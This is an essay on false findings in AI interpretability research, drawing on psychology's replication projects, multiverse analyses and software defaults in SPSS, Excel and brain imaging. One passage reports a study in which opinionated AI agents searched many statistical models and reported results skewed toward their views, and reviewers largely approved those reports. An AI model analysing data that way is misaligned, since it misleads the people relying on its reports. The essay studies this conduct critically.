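Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that the risk of false findings is higher when researchers have more defensible choices and when another run costs less. Psychologists have many such choices, but recruiting and paying participants limits how many they can try. Standard machine-learning benchmarks are cheap to run, but their fixed test sets and metrics leave less to choose. Vaccaro is concerned with experiments that treat AI models like participants in a psychology study, which offer many choices and cost cents per run.

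To illustrate this, she tested language models for anchoring, the tendency to shift an estimate towards a number one has just seen. She combined nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for handling outliers, for 2,430 specifications in total. On her index, zero means no anchoring, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' results ranged from below zero (reverse anchoring) to above 1. A researcher could pick three models from different families that all behaved like people and present their agreement as a robustness check.

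The simulation shows how much room there is for selection, but it doesn't estimate how often researchers select. It also mixes two problems, because the outlier rule changes the analysis of existing data while the other five choices change the experiment. If one model shows anchoring and another doesn't, both results may be correct, but it would be wrong to claim that language models in general show it. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports a related criticism by Del Giudice and Gangestad, who argue that most multiverse analyses, which run a large grid of specifications, treat the alternatives as interchangeable without justifying it.

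*Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) took a published study of software repositories, identified nine decisions in its analysis and ran all 3,072 combinations of plausible choices. Only six combinations reproduced the original findings. The same caution applies to this result, although it is hard to dismiss.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, studied how AI agents make such choices. They gave agents the same data and question but opposite opinions, such as support for or opposition to immigration. They told every agent to analyse the data rigorously and didn't tell any of them to reach a particular conclusion. Each agent tried 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report. In the first round, the two sides got nearly identical results. The gap between them widened as each agent decided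 what to try next, and widened again when the agents chose their final models. On the immigration question, opposing agents still disagreed after the team scrambled the data to remove any real relationship.

An analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. A separate AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the 160 final reports. Human experts checked a sample of 40, and most of them approved 78% of those reports. The experiment used survey and health data and agents with explicit opinions, so we can't use it to estimate how much an ordinary interpretability agent would distort its results. But it does show that reading the final report is a poor way to detect a selective search.

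No-code patching ranks high on Vaccaro's scale of flexibility. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, crossed seven kinds of choice in one circuit-finding library, taking every option from published code. For a single model and task, this gave 15,840 specifications, of which 7,561 yielded a circuit. A no-code interface usually offers fewer analytic choices, but users can still choose the model, where to patch and any prompts they like.

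A single run takes little time, but the time adds up for a person clicking by hand. If each patch takes 20 seconds, trying all 1,260 cells of the PatchLens grid described earlier would take seven hours. Boredom therefore limits how many analyses a user tries, somewhat as money does in psychology. It also stops the user from running the full sweep that would put a lucky result in context, and an agent removes both limits.

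Cheap experiments should help sceptics too. Horton and colleagues, who use language models as simulated economic agents, see little benefit in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Others argue that publishing the code is enough because anyone can then rerun it. Vaccaro replies that shared code lets others reproduce only the reported analysis, and that reviewers with deadlines are unlikely to explore alternatives. She would rather have researchers disclose their own search through those alternatives, using a preregistration template written for such experiments. A cheap experiment is easy to check, but a researcher who wants a result has more reason than a sceptic to run it a hundred times.

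### What interpretability researchers can do that psychologists can't

A saved patching experiment can return the same score every time, so researchers can change one setting and attribute any difference in the score to that setting. Psychologists can't repeat a study this exactly because the people in it are never in exactly the same state twice.

New data are also easy to get. The Beatles experiment had 20 participants, but a patching study can have thousands of prompts, and the researcher can keep half of them unseen until the hypothesis is fixed. But with enough prompts, even a trivially small effect becomes statistically significant, so the researcher has to decide how large an effect must be to matter. A thousand prompts from one template also provide little evidence about sentences with a different structure.

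Finally, researchers can build a system in which the effect they are looking for is absent. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on versions of the model with random weights, or on partly randomised versions, and comparing the scores:

p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as high as the real one) / (number of null models + 1)

If none of 20 null models matches the real one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. The choice of null model determines what the comparison tests. Randomising everything after the word vectors, for instance, tests whether the later layers add anything to what the words already supply. Some of these checks take no more compute than a single run of the model. Psychologists have no equivalent of a person with a randomised brain, and the salmon was a crude substitute. When researchers compared probes against null models, some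 apparently strong results no longer stood out.

### Findings that replicate and are still wrong

Most of the errors described so far come from chance and selection, so fresh data should expose them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four failure modes, and some of them would survive any number of replications:

| Failure | Example | Would new prompts expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | A head passes the threshold on 20 prompts by luck | Usually |
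| Misspecification | A behaviour depends on a hundred components, but the researcher allows only five, and the best circuit fits badly | Only if someone measures the fit |
| Non-identifiability | Two incompatible circuits reproduce the behaviour equally well | No, if both keep passing the same test |
| Mismatch between measure and claim | A probe can read sentiment, so the researcher concludes that the model uses it | No, the probe will work again |

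The paper treats non-identifiability as the deepest of these problems and gives a minimal example. A model receives an input X, which is 0 or 1. Components A and B each copy X, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. The model therefore has two routes from input to output, and either one alone would produce the same output.

The usual test for a circuit is to switch off everything outside it. Here the output is always right, whether A, B or both are left on. One researcher may publish A and another B, and each result will replicate perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help choose between them, because A and B are the same size.

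More data from the original test could not settle the question, but a different experiment can. It sets X to 1 and forces A to 0, leaving the rest of the model intact. If the circuit were A alone, the output would drop to 0, but it stays at 1 because of B. Forcing B to 0 instead rules out B alone in the same way. Only the circuit containing both components predicts every result.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for competing explanations of the same behavior in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained one network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs was 1. They found 85 circuits in it that performed the task perfectly. For each circuit, they found an average of about 536 ways to interpret it as a set of logic gates that fit the neurons' activity. As the width of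 the hidden layers increased from two neurons to five, the median number of these interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000.

These are toy networks, and language models might be different. Training a network on more tasks at once, up to about four, reduced the number of explanations, so a model that performs many tasks may have less room for duplicates. But *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports the same problem in language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, although the different circuits appear to do the same job, which is reassuring. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

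How much this matters depends on the claim. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation can be useful for predicting or controlling a model without being the only one. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that make the same predictions from different starting points. In the two-route model, it is true that component A is enough to produce the answer but false that the model produces the answer through A, so disabling A would not stop the behaviour.

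### How defaults cut both ways

A default removes one choice in the analysis for everyone who accepts it. In the example with 1,000 hypotheses, defaults that cut the false-positive rate from 30% to 5% would raise the share of findings that are true from 23% to 64%. This is an argument for push-button tools, since a programmer who builds each analysis from scratch has many more opportunities to adjust it.

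The benefit depends on users staying with the default. Someone who changes the settings only when the result is disappointing is again choosing the analysis based on its result. The default also has to fix more than one choice. When Mahale fixed the most influential choice, the evaluation metric, 59% of pairs of specifications still led to different claims about the model, down from 73%.

A bad default causes a different problem because it gives everyone the same error. Suppose a claim is false, and three teams test it with unrelated methods that each have a false-positive rate of 5%. The chance that all three teams find support for it is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. If all three instead use a tool whose default setting produces the false result 90% of the time, whatever the prompts, that chance rises to 73%, and their agreement will look like strong evidence.

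Heimersheim and Nanda's thought experiment on patching showed that corrupting components one at a time misses a pair in which either can do the job alone. If a popular tool only corrupts, every user will conclude that neither component matters. New prompts, large samples and preregistered plans won't correct the error, so users will keep replicating one another's false finding. The choice of replacement for a component's normal activation can matter as much. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* found that setting neurons to zero and replacing their values with ones from other inputs led to completely conflicting conclusions about the same neurons.

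Standard software pipelines have already inflated false positives across many brain-imaging studies. By the definitions used earlier, such findings are reproducible and may be replicable, but they are not robust. To catch the error, someone has to rerun the experiment with a different method. That takes a few seconds in a tool that exposes the method as a setting, but users of a tool that hides the setting may not know it exists.

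## What large replication projects found in psychology

Simulations by Simmons and colleagues showed how many false findings flexible analysis could produce. Psychologists have had to rerun published studies to find out how many findings actually fail to replicate.

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reports the best-known replication project, in which 270 contributors repeated 100 studies from the 2008 issues of three leading journals. The organisers released articles in small batches, starting with the first 20 in each journal, to limit teams' choice of studies. Each team normally took the last experiment in its article and tested one key result. Teams asked the original authors for materials and comments, and publicly registered their plans before running the studies. They often passed over studies that needed macaques or brain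 scanners, so the sample overrepresents inexpensive experiments.

Of the original studies, 97% reported a statistically significant effect, but only 36% of the replications found one in the same direction. The average effect fell by about half, from a correlation of 0.403 to 0.197. The replications had an average calculated power of 92%, so about 89 of them should have succeeded if every original effect had been real and accurately measured.

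Findings with stronger original evidence replicated more often. Replications succeeded for 63% of the original findings with a p-value below 0.001, but for only two of the 11 with a p-value above 0.04. Half of the effects in cognitive psychology replicated, compared with a quarter of those in social psychology. The experience of the original and replicating teams made little difference.

### Why a failed replication is not always a false positive

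The Open Science Collaboration warned against concluding that the 64% of findings that did not replicate were false. One reason for caution is that the 92% power figure holds only if the original effect sizes were accurate. A replication with 71 participants, about the median, has a 94% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.4 but only about a 39% chance of detecting one of 0.2. If every effect had been real but half as large as reported, roughly 36% of replications might well have succeeded.

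If the failed replications had been testing real effects that were too small to detect reliably, many of their p-values should have fallen just short of significance. Instead, the p-values were spread almost as evenly as they would be if there were no effects. The Collaboration concluded that low power could explain some of the failures but not all of them.

Gilbert, King and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on "Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science"*, objected that many replications were not faithful to the originals. One original study asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, while the replication asked Americans to imagine the consequences of a honeymoon. Another team repeated a study of Americans' attitudes towards African Americans using Italian participants. Replications succeeded 59.7% of the time when the original authors had endorsed the replication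 plan, compared with 15.4% when they had not.

Anderson, Bahník and colleagues (2016), in *Response to Comment on "Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science"*, replied that the original authors had recommended or endorsed three of the six changes that Gilbert's team criticised. The Italian replication had succeeded. The replications counted as unendorsed also included those of 18 original authors who never responded, and authors who doubted their own findings may have been less willing to endorse a test of them. Ratings of how closely each replication matched its original barely correlated with success (0.015).

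Gilbert and colleagues based their second argument on Many Labs, a project in which 36 laboratories each tried to repeat the same 16 studies. When Gilbert's team treated one laboratory's result as the original, 65.5% of the other laboratories' results fell within its 95% confidence interval. At that rate, about 34 of the Collaboration's 100 replications should have failed even if every original finding was true. When Many Labs pooled its data, 85% of the studies replicated.

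This comparison has a serious weakness, because random differences between laboratories would not make most replications find smaller effects. When two laboratories in Many Labs disagreed, the second was about as likely to find a larger effect as a smaller one, but in the Collaboration's project 83% of the replications found a smaller effect than the original study. Anderson and colleagues also pointed to Many Labs 3, a later project with a similar design, where only 30% of the findings replicated.

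Lakens (2016) considered the confidence-interval measure close to uninterpretable and said that nobody can know how many failures to expect from chance alone. The shrinking effects are better evidence of a problem because they do not depend on a cutoff between success and failure. They also suggest that, in interpretability research, a component whose patching score halves on new prompts may still matter, but less than the original score indicated.

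### Larger samples and newer papers

A much larger programme, SCORE, published its main results in April 2026. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), it ran for seven years, involved 865 researchers and drew on 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018. The papers covered psychology, economics, political science and other social sciences. Separate teams tested reproducibility, robustness and replicability, and found different rates for each:

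| Check | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Looked for the data behind 600 papers and repeated the original analysis for 143 | 53.6% reproduced precisely, 73.5% at least approximately |
| Robustness | Gave the data from each of 100 studies to at least five analysts | 74% of reanalyses reached the original conclusion |
| Replicability | Tested claims from 164 papers on independent data | 49.3% replicated |

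*Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) examined 600 papers. Authors had made data available for only 24% of them. Analysts precisely reproduced 77% of the papers whose authors shared both data and code, but only 11% of those for which they had to rebuild the dataset from public sources.

Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, found that all the analysts supported the original claim in 34 of the 100 studies. Agreement was no more likely in studies with large samples. This matters for patching, because a researcher can easily add thousands of prompts without settling whether logit difference or probability is the right metric. The project's figures may be too favourable, because the team excluded studies whose original results it could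 not reproduce.

Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) report in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* that 49.0% of 58 psychology papers replicated, close to the average for all fields. Across fields, the median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. The success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across 13 ways of judging success, so the figure of about half depends partly on which one the analyst chooses.

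The rise from 36% to 49% does not show that psychology improved, because the two projects sampled different journals and claims. Clearer Thinking's *Three Surprises From Attempting To Replicate Recent Studies in Top Psychology Journals* (2026) reports that its Transparent Replications project repeated 12 studies from randomly chosen recent papers, and that 10 of them (83%) completely or mostly replicated. The psychologists it surveyed had predicted 55%. With only 12 studies, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 98%, so the psychologists' prediction could still be right.

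Clearer Thinking found no clear case in which p-hacking had meaningfully affected a result. But in seven of its first 12 reports, it found what it calls "Importance Hacking", presenting a real, replicable result as more valuable than it is. Common forms included generalising too far and ignoring plausible alternative explanations. Repeating a study won't reveal either problem. Assuming that a model uses a property because a probe can detect it is the same kind of mistake.

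### What caused the failures

Small samples and selective publication together inflate published effects. With 56 participants, about the median for the Collaboration's original studies, a correlation must reach roughly 0.26 to be significant. If the true correlation is 0.2, a study of that size can produce a significant result only by overestimating it. If journals then publish mainly significant results, readers see mainly overestimates. Tyner and colleagues counted the results in 200 papers, without selecting for positive ones, and estimated that 89.6% were significant.

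The evidence for these causes is indirect but fairly strong. If they were at work, replications would usually find smaller effects, and findings with weak original evidence would fail more often. The Collaboration observed both. It reported all of its replications, so selective publication did not affect them.

The evidence on novelty is weaker. The Collaboration argued that scientists gain more from new findings than from checking old ones, and it found that surprising effects replicated less often. But the correlation was modest (−0.244), and surprising claims may simply be less likely to be true. Rewarding novelty would make the problem worse, because researchers would test more unlikely ideas and journals would publish the ones that appeared to work.

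John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) surveyed more than 2,000 psychologists about questionable research practices, giving some of them an incentive to answer truthfully. About half the respondents admitted having at some point reported only the studies that "worked". Vaccaro cites the survey as evidence that such practices were routine. Fiedler and Schwarz (2016) objected that whether someone has *ever* done something is weak evidence of how often they do it. When they also asked German psychologists about frequency, they estimated a far lower prevalence. Neither survey can show how many false findings the practices caused, because someone who left out a failed study may have had a good reason, and the published result may still be true.

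These projects provide almost no evidence that software caused the failures. The Collaboration's explanation focuses on low power, selective reporting and incentives. Tyner and colleagues list the usual explanations for low replication rates, including unreliable measures and poor quality control, but not software. Aczel and colleagues include software among the choices that can make analysts' results differ, but do not isolate its effect. Miske and colleagues mention coding mistakes, which people can make whether or not a program is easy to use.

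Easy-to-use software could still have contributed to the problem by making it quicker to try many analyses, but these projects were not designed to test that. Testing it would require comparing similar studies that used different tools. The reproducibility results do suggest that written code makes findings easier to reproduce. Among papers with both data and code, Miske and colleagues found that analysts could reproduce the findings of roughly six in ten with little more effort than running the code. However, researchers who shared their code may also have been more careful in other ways.

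### Which causes carry over to interpretability

| Cause of failure | In interpretability research |
|---|---|
| Small samples | Weaker for prompts, but still present for models and tasks |
| Differences between original and replication | Weaker when researchers share the model, prompts and settings |
| Flexible analysis | The opportunity is present; how often researchers exploit it is unmeasured |
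| Overstated conclusions | Present, but with no reliable estimate of how often |
| Selective publication | Unmeasured |
| Reward for novelty | Unmeasured |

New prompts are easy to produce, but interpretability researchers can still end up with a small sample, as Benz and colleagues did with their three edits. If a claim is about language models in general, the relevant sample size is the number of models tested, so a thousand prompts run on GPT-2 are a sample of one.

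Arguments about whether a replication matches the original study should also be easier to settle in interpretability research, because a sceptic can rerun a saved patching experiment exactly. Gilbert's and Anderson's teams could not run the honeymoon study on the original Israeli participants.

Flexible analysis may be a greater danger in interpretability than it was in psychology, given that Mahale counted thousands of specifications that yield a circuit. But no equivalent of the John survey shows how often interpretability researchers try several specifications and report only the best one. Published papers may not show this either. Vaccaro notes that papers on experiments on the behaviour of AI models may contain no trace of the models and prompts that researchers tried and dropped.

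The most important gap in the evidence concerns selective publication. Psychologists could compare the share of significant results in journals with the share in replications that reported every result. Interpretability researchers would need a similar record of the patches, probes and steering vectors that produced no useful result. Push-button tools could supply part of that record. Neuronpedia already stores steering runs, so its operators could count how many attempts users typically make before they share one.

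## The record of menu-driven and easy-to-use analysis software

The large replication projects did not test the effect of software, so we have to look for evidence in fields where researchers chose analyses from menus or relied on standard packages. Surveys in several of these fields measured how often problems occurred, but few can show that the software caused them.

### Factor analysis in SPSS

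Psychologists use exploratory factor analysis to look for a few hidden traits behind many measurements. If people who enjoy parties also tend to talk a lot and make friends easily, the analysis may group those three questionnaire answers under one factor, which the researcher might call extraversion. The researcher has to decide how to extract the factors, how many to keep, and how to rotate them, which means redrawing the axes so that each factor lines up with a distinct group of answers.

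Kellow (2005), in *Exploratory Factor Analysis in Two Measurement Journals*, says that the statistics packages SPSS and SAS guide users to one option for each decision. The packages extract principal components, which summarise all the variation in the data, including measurement error, whereas factor analysis models only the variation that the measurements share. They then keep every component with an eigenvalue above 1, which means it accounts for more variation than a single measured variable does. They also apply varimax rotation, which forces the factors to be uncorrelated, although psychological traits are usually correlated.

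*Repairing Tom Swift's Electric Factor Analysis Machine* (Preacher and MacCallum, 2003) retells an invented example of what can go wrong, from a 1967 article by Armstrong. An analyst called Tom Swift measures 63 metal boxes in 11 ways, including volume, weight and surface area. All 11 measurements depend on only five properties: thickness, width, length, density and cost per pound. Swift makes the three choices described above and finds three components, which he names compactness, intensity and shortness. The result looks excellent because the components account for 90.7% of the variation, but "intensity" combines density and cost per pound, which have no obvious connection. When Swift adds nine more measurements, such as hardness and melting point, density and cost per pound still end up in the same component.

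Armstrong meant this as a warning against using factor analysis to build theories. Preacher and MacCallum instead blame Swift's choices and show that careful choices can give meaningful results. They also list more than a dozen articles in respected journals that had recently used some or all of the methods Swift chose.

Two surveys measured how common these choices were. Kellow examined 212 factor analyses published in two journals between 1998 and 2003. Goretzko, Pham and Bühner (2019), in *Exploratory factor analysis*, examined 304 published in two other journals between 2007 and 2017.

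| Choice | Kellow, 1998–2003 | Goretzko and colleagues, 2007–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 64% | Excluded from the survey |
| Eigenvalue above 1 | Just over 45% | 56%, but the only rule in 10.5% |
| Varimax rotation | 47% | 9% |
| Parallel analysis, an alternative way to choose the number of factors | About 8% | 42% |

Kellow attributes the pattern in his survey to the "hegemony of default settings". This is plausible, but he did not record which package each study used, so he could not check whether SPSS users followed the defaults more often than other researchers did. The combination also predates SPSS. Armstrong's fictional analyst used it in 1967, a year before the first version appeared, so the programmers may have built in what researchers were already doing. In that case, the defaults could have sustained the habit but did not start it.

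Researchers also relied on conventions where the software had no default. In factor analysis, they have to decide how strongly a question must relate to a factor to count as part of it, and Kellow notes that SPSS and SAS leave this entirely to the user. Most researchers who set a cutoff used 0.3 or 0.4, and he traces both numbers to textbooks. Someone who writes a patching experiment from scratch may likewise copy a threshold from a well-known paper, which would be no easier to defend than a software default.

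The later survey gives some grounds for optimism. Varimax's share of analyses fell from 53% in a review of papers from 1991 to 1995 to 9% in the later survey, a large drop even allowing for the different journals covered. The earlier review, published in 1999, strongly recommended rotations that allow factors to correlate, and every study in the later survey that cited it used such a rotation. Goretzko and colleagues credit teaching with some of the improvement, although researchers who read and cite methods papers were probably more careful to begin with.

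Researchers have been slower to give up the eigenvalue rule. In the later survey, they usually combined it with other methods, but *A Systematic Review of Methods and Criteria Standard Proposal* found it in 62% of 45 studies of team sports. *Dimensionality of the Pittsburgh Sleep Quality Index*, a review of research on one sleep questionnaire, found that 15 studies used the rule and that few of the studies it covered justified their choice of extraction or rotation method.

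Parallel analysis is a better method for many datasets. It compares the eigenvalues from the real data with those from random data of the same size, and keeps only the factors whose eigenvalues are larger than the random ones. The random data serve as a null baseline, which the tools for patching and steering mostly lack. The blog post *SPSS defaults that can lead you astray when performing exploratory factor analysis* explains that SPSS users had to run a separate syntax file to get parallel analysis, whereas the free programs jamovi and JASP included it in their menus. A menu can therefore make the better method as easy to use as the worse one. Goretzko's (2020) thesis, *Factor Retention Revised*, similarly suggests that an accurate, easy-to-use method may improve practice.

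### Gene names in Excel

Varimax at least appears by name in the menu and usually in the published paper, but users may never notice that Excel automatically converts text that looks like a date into a date. The gene SEPT2 becomes 2 September, and MARCH1 becomes 1 March.

Researchers first warned in 2004 that Excel can introduce errors into gene names. Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta (2016), in *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*, scanned the Excel files attached to papers in 18 journals from 2005 to 2015. Of the 3,597 papers with gene lists, 704 (19.6%) contained gene name errors. The team checked every suspect file by hand and found only ten false positives. In the journal that had published the 2004 warning, 13.8% of papers with gene lists still had errors.

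The 2016 study attracted wide attention, but the errors continued. Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021), in *Gene name errors*, scanned papers from 2014 to 2020 and found errors in 3,436 of the 11,117 that had gene lists, or 30.9%. Their scan covered many more journals and also caught dates that Excel had turned into five-digit numbers, so the rise from the 2016 figure does not mean that researchers had become more careless. Within the new scan, the yearly rate stayed between 28% and 33% and showed no sign of falling after 2016. *Gene Updater*, which presents a tool for repairing the names, found date errors in 28 of 81 gene files that a group of journals published in June 2022.

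Errors were more common in prestigious journals, appearing in 44% of the relevant papers in *Nature* and 53% of those in *Cell*. Abeysooriya and colleagues suspect this is because papers in such journals have more and longer gene lists, although they did not test the explanation. Even if an error in any one gene is unlikely, a file with thousands of rows has a large chance of containing at least one.

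Switching spreadsheet programs did not reliably prevent the errors either. In 2016, Ziemann and colleagues found that Google Sheets left gene names unchanged while LibreOffice converted them. Five years later, Abeysooriya and colleagues found the reverse. A researcher who had moved to Google Sheets on the earlier advice could have ended up with the error they were trying to avoid.

The committee that names human genes eventually changed SEPT1 to SEPTIN1 and MARCH1 to MARCHF1, and by the summer of 2020 it had renamed about 27 genes. This helped only researchers studying species whose genes had been renamed. Abeysooriya and colleagues found 1,544 vulnerable gene names across 104 groups of organisms.

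In October 2023, Microsoft widely released an Excel setting that turns off the conversion, as MyBroadband's *Microsoft adds Excel setting to fix scientific data mess-up* (2023) reported. According to Microsoft's *Set automatic data conversions*, the conversion still happens by default, and even when it is turned off, Excel may treat text with a space or hyphen, such as "JAN-1", as a date. The setting helps people who already know about the problem, who were the least likely to need help.

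These errors probably changed few scientific conclusions. Most of the damaged files also contained other information that could identify the genes, though 166 of the 987 files in the 2016 survey did not. The errors are more dangerous for anyone who reuses a list without noticing that some genes are missing. Abeysooriya and colleagues regard the errors as a symptom of relying on software that changes data silently and leaves no audit trail.

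Unlike most of the evidence on factor analysis, the gene-name surveys establish a cause. Excel itself converts the names to dates, and anyone can reproduce the error by typing SEPT2 into an old version. The surveys also show that seventeen years of warnings had little effect while the default stayed the same. Researchers may have abandoned varimax more readily because they and their reviewers could see the choice. If so, the most dangerous defaults in interpretability tools are those that never appear on the screen, such as how the software prepares a prompt before running the model.

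### False positives in brain imaging

Brain-imaging packages automate far more complicated decisions than a spreadsheet does. A scanner divides the brain into thousands of small cubes called voxels, and the software tests each one for activity related to a task. When Bennett and colleagues (2009) scanned the dead salmon, they found 16 active voxels out of 8,064 using a threshold that did not correct for the number of tests. With standard corrections, they found none.

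Users could avoid the mistake shown in the salmon study, because the software packages already offered corrections. *Cluster failure* (Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson, 2016) found a problem with the corrections themselves. Many researchers look for clusters of neighbouring active voxels, on the theory that noise should rarely produce a large cluster. To set the minimum size, the software has to assume how noise in one part of the brain relates to noise nearby.

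Eklund's team tested this assumption with resting scans of 499 healthy people. They repeatedly drew random groups and analysed the scans as if the people had been performing a task, so any effect the software found was false. They ran about three million group analyses with three popular packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI. A correct method would have found an effect in 5% of analyses, but for clusters the rate reached 70% under some settings.

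The software discards voxels below a first threshold before it looks for clusters. False positives were much more common when this threshold was a p-value of 0.01, the default in FSL, than when it was 0.001, the default in SPM. Testing each voxel separately kept the false-positive rate under control, although it was often too strict. The rate was also under control in many of the permutation tests, which shuffle the real data to estimate what chance would produce instead of relying on the assumption about noise.

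The paper originally said that its results called into question some 40,000 studies, roughly the number in the whole field. The journal later published a correction that replaced the figure with "a number of" studies. Nichols separately estimated that about 3,500 papers had used the riskier threshold of 0.01 for cluster tests. Even those papers were not necessarily wrong, because a strong effect would survive a better test. He also estimated that about 13,000 papers had used no correction for multiple tests at all, so the problem shown by the salmon study may have affected more papers than the software flaw did.

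Menus didn't cause the flaw, since programmers who called the same methods from a script got the same results. The team also found a 15-year-old bug in an AFNI program that people normally run by typing commands. Thousands of researchers had relied on these packages without discovering the inflated error rates. Having many users helps reveal a fault only if someone runs the tool on data where the right answer is already known.

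In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) tested how much analysts' choices affect results. They gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people making gambling decisions and asked each to test the same nine hypotheses. No two teams chose identical procedures. On average, a fifth of the teams disagreed with the majority about whether a hypothesis had support.

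A team's choice of package helped predict its answer. The odds of reporting a significant result were almost seven times higher for teams that used FSL than for those that used SPM. This is only a correlation, because teams chose their own packages and those that preferred FSL may have differed in other ways. The smoothness of a team's images also predicted its answers. Many teams had similar underlying brain maps even when their yes-or-no conclusions differed, so much of the disagreement arose in later steps, such as setting the threshold. Circuit research could have the same problem if two tools give high scores to the same components but use different cutoffs for including them in the circuit.

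### Dashboards that update every day

Companies use online A/B tests to compare two versions of a web page by showing each to a random half of the visitors. Commercial platforms put the results on a dashboard that updates as people visit, so a company can stop the test whenever the new version looks better. Stopping this way produces extra false positives unless the statistical method accounts for it, just as adding participants until a result becomes significant does.

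Berman, Pekelis and colleagues (2018), in *p-Hacking and False Discovery in A/B Testing*, studied 2,101 tests on one platform. They found a jump in the chance that a user would stop a test on the day a positive effect crossed 90% confidence, and estimated that more than half of users stopped because it had crossed that level. Among those tests, early stopping raised the share of positive findings that were false from 33% to about 40%.

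Early stopping accounts for only a small part of that 40%, because a third of the findings would have been false even without it. The team estimated that at least 70% of the changes companies tried had no real effect, so Bird's base-rate argument applies here too.

Miller and Hosanagar, in *An Investigation of p-Hacking in E-Commerce A/B Testing*, looked for signs of this stopping behaviour in tests from a different source and found no meaningful evidence of it. Both results could be right, since platforms differ in what they display and who uses them. A company loses money if it adopts a useless change, whereas a researcher may be rewarded for a false discovery. Evidence from A/B tests could therefore understate the temptation for someone who wants to publish a striking patching result.

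### Floods of similar papers

Easy tools can also change how many papers researchers write. NHANES is a long-running survey of Americans' health whose data anyone can download. Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries, based on the NHANES US national health database*, counted papers that each linked a single factor to a single health condition:

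| Period | Papers |
|---|---|
| 2014–2021 | About 4 a year |
| 2022 | 33 |
| 2023 | 82 |
| 2024, to early October | 190 |

Most of the conditions in these papers have many causes, so testing one factor at a time is a poor way to study them. The team also corrected 28 published associations with depression for the number of tests, and only 13 remained significant.

Something similar has happened with Mendelian randomization, which uses inherited genetic differences as a natural experiment. If people with genes for higher cholesterol have more heart attacks, this suggests that cholesterol causes them, provided the genes do not affect the heart in some other way. A platform called MR-Base let researchers run these analyses on public data through a web page or a short script. Stender and colleagues (2024) complain in *Reclaiming mendelian randomization from the deluge of papers and misleading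 findings* that many authors now combine whatever datasets are available without having a good reason to expect an effect or seriously checking the assumptions.

Neither case isolates the effect of the software. The NHANES papers multiplied just as AI writing tools became popular, and some authors may have bought papers from "paper mills" or needed publications for promotion. Software that downloads NHANES data straight into R or Python also made the work faster, so the increase came at least partly through code. Free data, a standard method and a reward for each paper seem to be enough to produce such an increase. Interpretability already has the first two, since anyone can download an open model and patch it on a new set of prompts.

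### Menus that keep records and scripts that fail

Menu-driven software can record what the user did. Galaxy, a web platform for analysing genetic data without programming, keeps a history of the tools, inputs and settings used to produce each result. Users can share the history or turn it into a workflow to run on other data. SPSS can write a user's menu choices as commands, known as syntax, which another person can read and rerun. UCLA OARC, for instance, supplies a syntax file with its online seminar on factor analysis in SPSS. A shared Galaxy history may be a better record of an analysis than a programmer's description in a paper.

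Sharing code does not guarantee that others can repeat the work. Hodges, Stone and colleagues (2022), in *Researcher degrees of freedom in statistical software contribute to unreliable results*, cite an investigation of 2,000 studies that had shared R code. For 74% of them, the code did not run without an error. Some scripts failed for fixable reasons, such as a missing file or a newer version of a package, but a reader without the original setup would still have been unable to run them.

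Hodges and colleagues also ran the same statistical tests in SPSS, SAS, Stata and R. For one common test on a two-by-two table, the p-values from different packages differed by 0.005 to 0.162, depending largely on the sample size. Some packages apply a correction by default that others do not. The difference could easily change whether a result counts as significant, and R users would be no more likely to notice it than SPSS users.

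Grieder and Steiner (2021), in *Algorithmic jingle jungle*, offer the closest thing to a direct comparison between a menu-driven package and a programming language. They became interested after a reviewer suggested checking a factor analysis in a second program, which gave a different answer. They then analysed 247 real datasets with both SPSS's method and that of a popular R package. Both methods gave usable solutions for 216. In 42% of these, the two methods assigned at least one questionnaire item or test score to different factors, even though the procedures had the same name.

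A simulation study compared the two programs' accuracy on 216,000 datasets with known factors. Neither program was always more accurate. Averaged over the study's measures of accuracy, SPSS's method was among the best for 86% of the simulated structures, compared with 72% to 80% for two versions of the R method. The structure of the data affected accuracy more than the choice of program did. Both programs did badly when each factor had few measurements or when the factors overlapped heavily.

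This comparison covers software packages, not their users, so it doesn't show whether people who work from menus make more mistakes than equally trained people who write code. None of the other studies described here compares the two groups' error rates either. The comparison does remove one reason to assume that the programmer's answer is better, because a command in R also has defaults.

R has an advantage when two programs disagree, because anyone can read its code. Grieder and Steiner had to reconstruct SPSS's method from its manual. They recommend treating the disagreement as useful information, since a solution that changes between methods probably rests on weak data. Their free package includes a function that runs many versions of the analysis and averages the results, so a user can see how much the answer varies without programming each version.

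## User studies and surveys of wider access

Most researchers who studied older analysis software counted mistakes in published papers without watching anyone make them. A few teams have since measured the effects of giving more people access to a tool, including how well users understand its output and how often they are wrong.

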